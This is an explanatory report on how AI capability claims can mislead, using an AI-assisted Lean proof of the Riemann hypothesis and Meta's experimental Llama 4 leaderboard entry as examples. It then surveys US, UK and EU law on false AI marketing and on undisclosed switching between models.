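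The 2025 results are better evidence of learned ability because no proof checker rejected the models' mistakes along the way. Google's model still explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, so its result didn't come from one plain attempt. Written proofs also need trustworthy graders. Epoch AI criticised xAI for marking Grok 4's answers to another contest, the USAMO, in-house and with little transparency.

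A Lean proof needs no grader, but someone has to confirm that its formal statement matches the original problem. A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is right. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In that paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

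### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps determine how often prime numbers occur. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. The mathematician, the model and the checker contributed in quite different ways.

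Alpöge supplied the direction. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had studied the tools it might need. In his statement, he describes combining two very different ideas in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and then guiding the work to the right counterpart in the full problem. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a related announcement by OpenAI and ends on 16 November, so another company's work also played a part.

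Claude did much of the rest. Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line" and gives one of what he says were tens of examples. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X over the primes and their powers, so a sum of length one million would use a thousand lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this single line to astonish other mathematicians. He and Claude also translated the argument into Lean.

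*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks that established that the result was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement and not an easier claim under the same name. Several independently written checkers then accepted every step of the proof.

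*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

These checks would have come out the same if Alpöge had written every line by hand or if Claude had worked alone, so they establish whether the theorem is true but not who had which idea. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's own account. His employer benefits when Claude gets the credit, but he was giving up credit for the most famous result in his field, which makes his account more believable.

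Lean probably also helped during the search by showing which steps failed, and this kind of help can make a large difference. A model that gets a step right once in a hundred independent attempts needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. It then needs a checker to find the attempt that works, because it has no other reliable way to choose among hundreds of plausible answers.

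#### How far the result carries over

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have produced the proof alone and that the achievement may not carry over to other fields, because medicine and business have nothing like Lean or Mathlib's two million lines of checked mathematics. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

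An earlier attempt gives some support to his view that Alpöge's guidance was essential. Anthropic staff had previously set Claude to work on the hypothesis, and it found a new partial result but no proof. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the later work may have used a stronger model. But models can do original mathematics with much less guidance. According to Torres, most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, though none of them settled the Riemann hypothesis.

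Marcus is right that Lean works only for formal proof, and that limit is the best reason not to expect equal success where nothing can reject a wrong answer. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue was built for chess and Claude is a general model. A proof checker also doesn't provide the right length for a chain of theta lifts. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines of Lean, which passed Rubinstein's checks too.

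The mathematician Kit Yates takes nearly the opposite view in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Yates expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental work there is. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a proof that a human expert steered. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, leaves open the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

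People also don't yet understand the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the proof the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Until mathematicians can follow the argument, they will find it hard to judge how original Claude's contribution was.

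### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Even without tools, a score can mislead if it belongs to a different set of weights. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weights model. Meta announced in a launch post, reproduced by Willison, that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Meta in second place, but the version voters had seen was different from the one Meta released.

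LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Voters may prefer such answers even when they are no more accurate. LMArena tightened its rules and wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised for human preference.

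Meta had partly disclosed the difference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the entry had "Experimental" in its name and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But the entry carried no warning that the freely available model might do worse.

The released version did much worse than the experimental one, coming 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It was still a decent model for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the release, on an index that draws on many tests. The experimental model's appeal to voters was an ability learned in its weights, but people who downloaded Maverick didn't get those weights.

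### What a capability claim should state

A claim about what an AI can do should state at least four things:

- Which exact model produced the result, including its version, reasoning setting and any fallback model, and whether customers can use that version.
- Which tools it had, what they could reach, and how it did without them.
- How many attempts and agents it used, how long it could work, and how the final answer was chosen from among them.
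- What people did, including choosing the approach, translating the problem, correcting the model along the way and grading the result.

An adequate claim can still be short. For an imaginary model, it might read: "Version 2.1, at high effort, answered 61% of the questions on its first attempt without tools and 70% with web search and Python. Nobody helped it, and outside experts marked the answers."

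A research result needs a longer record. For the Riemann proof, the record would include the version of Claude, the number of abandoned approaches, and dated logs that historians could use to tell Alpöge's ideas from the model's.

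## What do false AI claims cost, and what does the law do about them?

False AI claims have allegedly cost buyers and investors tens of millions of dollars in individual US cases. No reliable total exists, and none of these losses came from a silent switch between models. American law already forbids a company from selling one model and serving another if the difference would matter to customers. Neither American law nor the European Union's AI Act generally requires a company that names no model to reveal which one answered.

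### Who loses, and how much

Buyers are the most obvious losers. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, announced a group of AI cases. One was against Ascend Ecom, which sold online shops and promised that AI would help make them profitable. According to PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes* (2024), Ascend allegedly defrauded its customers of at least $25 million. AI was only part of the sales pitch, so the figure doesn't show how much extra people paid because of the AI claims. Overcharging for a particular model is easier to measure, as with the reseller that charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini.

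Buyers can also trust a product too much. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI writing and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found it to be 53% accurate. Suppose an editor checks 100 articles, 20 of them written by AI, and the tool is equally accurate on both kinds. At 98% accuracy, it would flag about 21 articles, nearly all of them correctly. At 53%, it would flag about 48, only 11 of them correctly, and about 37 honest writers would be falsely accused. An editor who believed the advertisement would have little reason to doubt the flags.

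Investors can lose almost everything they put in, as Nate's backers did with their roughly $42 million. In a large listed company, the loss caused by a false claim is harder to isolate because the share price falls for many reasons at once.

False AI claims take sales from honest competitors. Suppose a reseller pays $10 to supply a certain amount of text from a good model and $2 to supply it from a poor one. A dishonest reseller who sells the poor model under the good one's name for $8 makes $6, while an honest reseller who matched that price would lose $2. If customers can't tell the difference, the honest reseller has to leave the market or start cheating. When the FTC announced the Workado case, it also complained that false AI claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers, but it didn't estimate the harm.

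Regulators can overestimate a model's danger when a hidden tool makes it look more capable than it is, or underestimate the danger when a hidden safety switch makes it look less capable. The second error matters if somebody steals the weights and runs them without the switch. If Anthropic had not disclosed Fable 5's fallback, for example, government testers could have underestimated the model.

### The test in US consumer law

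Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC must establish that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also establish that the claim, omission or practice is material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

Before making a factual claim, a company also needs a reasonable basis for it, so claiming an untested accuracy figure is unlawful even if the figure later proves correct. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim fooled anyone. It also doesn't have to prove a bad motive. That point is settled, and Sayyed (2026) accepts it in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, while criticising much else about the agency's approach to AI.

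#### Choosing model A and getting model B

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a plan advertised as including model A. The subscriber picks A from the menu and asks a question. Software sends the question to model B, which is cheaper to run, and the reply does not show the switch.

A company that offers "A" in a menu comes close to saying outright that A will answer. By not mentioning B, it also omits information. Under the FTC's policy, an omission can be deceptive if it leaves customers with a false belief the company itself created, but not every omission of useful information is deceptive. The nearest traditional offence is bait and switch, in which a shop advertises something it does not intend to sell. The comparison is weaker if A answers most of the messages.

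A reasonable customer who selects A and gets an unlabelled reply will assume that A wrote it, so an undisclosed switch could mislead them. A help page that mentions occasional switches may not be enough, because the FTC considers the overall impression and its policy warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim. The FTC also judges a practice aimed at specialists by what those specialists know. A programmer may be expected to read the model's name in an API response, but few people chatting on a phone would know that such a record exists.

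Materiality is probably the easiest part to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a company wouldn't otherwise make them, and it usually presumes the same of information about a product's cost or performance. This customer also chose A deliberately, which suggests the choice of model mattered to them. If the plan with A costs more than one without it, the price difference is further evidence.

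The company's best argument is that B was the better model for that message, perhaps because the subject was sensitive. That might persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but a good motive is no defence to a misleading claim. If the company advertises that B's answers are at least as good, it also needs test results to support that. Similarly, a company that told users to ask the chatbot which model was active, as OpenAI did during the dispute over its safety router, would need evidence that the chatbot usually gets this right.

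The basic case would therefore probably meet all three parts of the test. Small changes to the facts could alter the result:

| Variation | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An API bills for A at A's price and runs B | Deceptive | The bill misstates what the customer bought |
| The menu offers A, and only a help page mentions switches | Uncertain | Typical users may never see the page |
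| The menu offers A, and a clear label on the reply names B | Probably not deceptive | The user learns of the switch at once, though the plan's advertising could still mislead |
| The product names no model, and a router chooses one | Probably not deceptive | The company has made no claim about the model |
| A answers, but an unmentioned calculator does the sum | Usually not deceptive | Customers wanted a correct sum, unless the advertising promised that A works unaided |

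These results are predictions from the FTC's general policy. None of the enforcement cases described below involved a silent switch between models.

### The test for statements to investors

Securities law covers what companies tell investors. Its main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as statements that mislead because they leave something out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. To violate the rule, a company must have acted knowingly or recklessly, although some other provisions require only carelessness.

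Complete silence is usually safe under this rule. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes a statement misleading.

Serving B to a subscriber who chose A therefore doesn't by itself defraud investors, but it could once the company talks to them about its profits. Suppose the company has 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and each costs $15 a month to serve with A or $5 with B. If the company silently moves 60% of the use to B, the average cost falls to $9 and monthly profit rises from $50 million to $110 million.

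If the company tells investors that A has become much cheaper to run, the statement is false and surely material, because the extra profit could disappear when subscribers found out. If it reports only that profit has risen, the case is harder. If B answers 1% of messages, profit changes by about $1 million a month, and an investor might reasonably not care. A subscriber whose question was among that 1% might care a great deal, so the same switch can be material under consumer protection law but not under securities law.

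Unlike the SEC, investors who sue for themselves must prove that they lost money. They must also show that they relied on the false statement and that the truth, when it emerged, caused their loss. In June 2025, Apple shareholders filed a proposed class action in California alleging that the company had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI to its voice assistant, Siri. The complaint, which contains only allegations, concerns a delayed feature rather than a hidden component. Investors suing over hidden routing would also have to prove that the routing took place, without access to the company's logs.

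### What regulators have done

On 18 March 2024, the SEC announced its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had claimed that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting "which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC found that it did not have the AI capabilities it claimed. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its forecasts as AI-driven. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

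Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) notes that the SEC relied on sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act. These sections don't require proof that the adviser meant to deceive, which makes cases under them much easier to bring than fraud cases under Rule 10b-5. They apply only to investment advisers, so the SEC couldn't use them against a chatbot company.

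The FTC followed on 25 September 2024, announcing five actions under the name Operation AI Comply (FTC, 2024). Its best-known target was DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". A proposed settlement would require the company to pay $193,000, stop misleading people and tell certain subscribers about the case (FTC, 2024). Another of the five cases concerned software that could write fake reviews, which is a misuse of working AI rather than a false claim about it.

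The Workado case came closest to the question of what a model can do. Workado claimed to have developed its AI detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the detector's model was trained to classify only academic writing. If so, the company was selling a real AI system that could classify academic writing, but advertising it as having a much broader ability.

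| Company | Claim at issue | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI that learned from clients' data | March 2024 | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | March 2024 | $175,000 penalty |
| Evolv | AI that detects weapons | November 2024 | Settlement filed in court |
| IntelliVision | Performance of facial recognition | January 2025 | Final order |
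| DoNotPay | AI that can replace a lawyer | January 2025 | Final order; $193,000 |
| Workado | 98% accuracy | August 2025 | Final order; evidence required for future claims |

The two SEC penalties total $400,000. By comparison, the SEC (2026) obtained orders for $343 million in civil penalties in the year to September 2026. The sums were small partly because the firms were small, and Presto paid no fine.

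The Workado order, which the FTC finalized in August 2025, mostly governs future conduct. The company must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the case and file compliance reports for four years. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088. For hidden routing, the duty to keep evidence may be the most useful part to copy, because a company that had to log which model answered couldn't later claim that nobody knew.

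Regulators have also addressed what counts as using AI. Inside Global Tech's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI-Enabled Products* (2024) quotes the FTC's warning that using an AI tool during development is not the same as selling a product "with AI inside". For example, using a chatbot to help design a toothbrush does not make it an AI toothbrush.

### The SEC's interest in AI companies in late 2026

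On 30 October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He wants to know whether "people are making accurate disclosures about material information", and said "enforcement will be present" where they are not.

The interview took place while technology shares were falling, and investors mainly feared a bubble fed by circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another's purchases. Woodcock did not mention routing. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that he is also watching for companies that fail to disclose their own use of AI properly, a concern closer to the Presto case.

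The SEC has no special rule for AI disclosure. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that earlier staff guidance and an advisory committee's proposal on the subject never became Commission rules. A company that misdescribes its AI to investors therefore faces the same test as one that misdescribes any other part of its business.

### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

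The FTC's newest proposal goes beyond false advertising. On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The notice, FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July.

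According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), AI companies present their products, openly or by implication, as aiming to give accurate and useful answers, and users reasonably expect this. A company may therefore be deceiving users if it deliberately designs its system to pursue some other objective without telling them. Errors that come from the limits of the technology, such as hallucinations, generally don't count as deception. A clear and prominent disclosure can prevent liability, but one buried in the terms of service can't.

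Read literally, the draft proposal would cover much hidden routing. In Inside Privacy's summary, it refers to "ideological or other objectives", and saving money by sending hard questions to a weaker model is an objective few users would guess. But nearly all the examples are ideological. The draft also accepts, in a passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, that users might reasonably expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and relevance. A company would no doubt add speed and cost to that list.

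Safety routing fits the proposal awkwardly. According to Sayyed, a footnote exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, and some refusals, without explaining why they aren't deceptive. An undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from what they wanted just as much as a slanted answer does. Sayyed concludes that either both need disclosure or neither does, unless there is evidence that users expect one and not the other. That seems right, and it applies equally to a safety router that swaps models without telling users, whether or not the swap is wise.

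Groups with differing politics objected to the proposal. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that it identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request for Public Comment* accuses the FTC of making itself an arbiter of truth. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, asks the agency to withdraw the proposal. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, ask for the same in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They argue that choices about what a model should say are protected speech, and that the FTC's earlier AI cases were sound because each concerned a claim about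 what a product could do.

The evidence about what users expect is also incomplete. The FTC cites a figure that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies train the systems. The FTC could find out by surveying users or by using its power to order companies to supply information.

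Sayyed suggests limiting the proposal to facts that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. This change would make the proposal more useful for hidden routing, because the company's logs can show which model wrote an answer, and no official would have to decide whether the answer was biased.

### State attorneys general

Each US state has its own law against deceptive business practices, which its attorney general can enforce without waiting for the FTC. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records. Paxton alleged that the very low error rates the company advertised were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it defined and calculated such figures.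 As in the Workado case, the state applied ordinary consumer law to a numerical claim about a model's performance.

States have also passed AI laws, which the FTC's proposal would restrict. The FTC argues that federal law overrides a state law that pushes companies to alter their systems' answers, and cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. Sayyed finds no conflict, because a company could alter its system as Colorado requires and tell users about the change. The three digital-rights groups add that a policy statement doesn't have the force of law, so it can't override a state law by itself. Neither side disputes that a state can punish a plain lie about which model a customer is getting.

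### Britain

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded body that rules on complaints about advertisements, published guidance on AI assistants in August 2026. *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* stresses that the ASA's code covers advertisements, not the products themselves. The ASA could therefore act against an advertisement that promised model A but could not investigate the router.

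Within that limit, the ASA's approach resembles the FTC's. Advertisers must hold evidence for objective claims. If an advertisement says a diet app can work out the nutrients in a meal from a photograph, and the advertiser has no evidence that the app is accurate, the ASA could find the advertisement misleading. It would probably also object if the app analysed the photograph for free but charged for its advice, and the advertisement didn't say so. Vague promises about productivity may pass as obvious exaggeration.

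MediaWrites' *AI and advertising* summarises earlier ASA advice on AI washing as a warning not to claim falsely that a product uses AI. It also draws the FTC's distinction between using AI to develop a product and having AI in the finished product. The ASA also looks for problems without waiting for complaints. For its *AI as a Marketing Term Report*, it collected about 16,000 paid advertisements with a monitoring system that scans more than 3 million a month.

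The ASA can have an advertisement withdrawn but doesn't impose fines. Since April 2025, when the consumer part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act took effect, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. The Act bans leaving out material information as well as stating falsehoods. The ban applies to the product and the sale, so the Authority could act against an undisclosed switch between models where the ASA could not.

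### The European Union

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act require companies to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark artificially generated images, sound, video and text. Article 50 does not require a company to say which model wrote a chatbot's reply or which tool supplied a number. A company whose "AI" was really a worker in a call centre would not have to disclose this under Article 50 either.

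Article 53 comes somewhat closer by requiring makers of general-purpose models to give technical information to businesses that build products on them, and to the authorities on request. A travel company that builds an assistant on someone else's model should therefore learn what that model can and can't do. The article doesn't give the traveller who uses the assistant the same right, or require a record of which model handled each request.

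Europeans who chose A and got B would do better under an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans false or misleading information about a product's main characteristics. It also bans leaving out material information that an average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The worked case would probably come out much as it does under the FTC's test. But the directive protects only consumers, so a business that bought API access under the wrong model's name would have to rely on contract law or the separate rules on misleading advertising aimed at traders.

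### Should companies have to disclose routing?

The enforcement record supports people who think existing law is enough. When the FTC announced its 2024 cases, its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", as PYMNTS's *FTC Enforcement Sweep Targets ‘Fever Pitch’ of AI Scams* reports. Regulators have since applied laws from the 1910s to the 1940s to AI lawyers, weapons scanners and writing detectors that didn't work as advertised, without needing a new statute. General rules also stay relevant longer than technical ones, since a duty written in 2023 to disclose "plugins" would already look outdated.

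A broad duty to disclose would also have drawbacks. One chatbot answer may involve a router, two filters, a search company and a code interpreter, and users would soon stop reading a list of them under every reply. Some secrecy may also make safety filters harder to evade, as Anthropic argued even while it gave up Fable 5's invisible filter. In the United States, the duty would also have to survive a free-speech challenge.

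Deception law depends on a claim, and a company can avoid making one. If it replaces its menu of models with a single button marked "Assistant", it can change the model behind it as often as it likes. Existing law applies only if the advertising promises something the new model can't do. The law may even reward vagueness, since naming models creates a legal risk that less open companies avoid.

Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing. A subscriber who gets B instead of A usually can't tell, and the statistical tests that might reveal the switch need a trusted copy of A. With the invented figures above, silent switching brought in an extra $60 million a month. If the chance of getting caught was one in ten, the penalty would have to reach $600 million to cancel the expected gain from a single month. But the payments in the AI-washing cases so far have been a few hundred thousand dollars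 each, and in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's power to recover customers' money. A large company would also risk its reputation, which may deter it more than any fine.

The FTC has previously required sellers to disclose information even when they had made no false claim. Its R-Value Rule sets out how to test home insulation and requires sellers to give the result in their advertising. According to the 1983 policy, this general duty rests on unfairness rather than deception, because buyers had no standard measure and could not reasonably protect themselves. Users of AI products are in much the same position. The parallel is imperfect because an R-value measures how well insulation works, while a model's name tells most people little about how good its answers are. The name still matters to people who chose or paid for that model.

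A narrow duty could avoid most of the objections. It would apply when a customer has selected a model by name or is paying the price set for a named model. If a different model answers, the company would have to name it in the reply or the API response. The company would also have to disclose when people do a substantial part of work it sells as automated. Calculators, search engines and routers inside a product that names no model would stay under the ordinary law of deception.

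Such a duty would cost companies little, because Claude's labels and Codex's response data already largely provide the means to meet it. It would also have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. American law lets the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", and the three digital-rights groups suggest that even a requirement to publish system prompts might qualify, partly because the text already exists. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. A model's name is shorter and less open to dispute than a system prompt.

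Secret filters are the hardest case because an attacker who sees a notice naming the substitute model learns that something set off the filter, even if the notice doesn't reveal which word. A regulator could allow an exception for grave dangers, such as help with biological weapons, provided the company disclosed in general terms that such switches happen and kept a log for inspectors. An exception for "safety" in general would be too wide, since it could cover a harmless request for a summary.

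A dishonest company could print a false label, and customers could check it no more easily than they can check the menu. But the company would then be making a written claim about each answer, where it now makes none. To prove a label false, an investigator would need only the company's logs and one employee willing to explain them, and would no longer have to argue about what a reasonable person might have understood from a menu.
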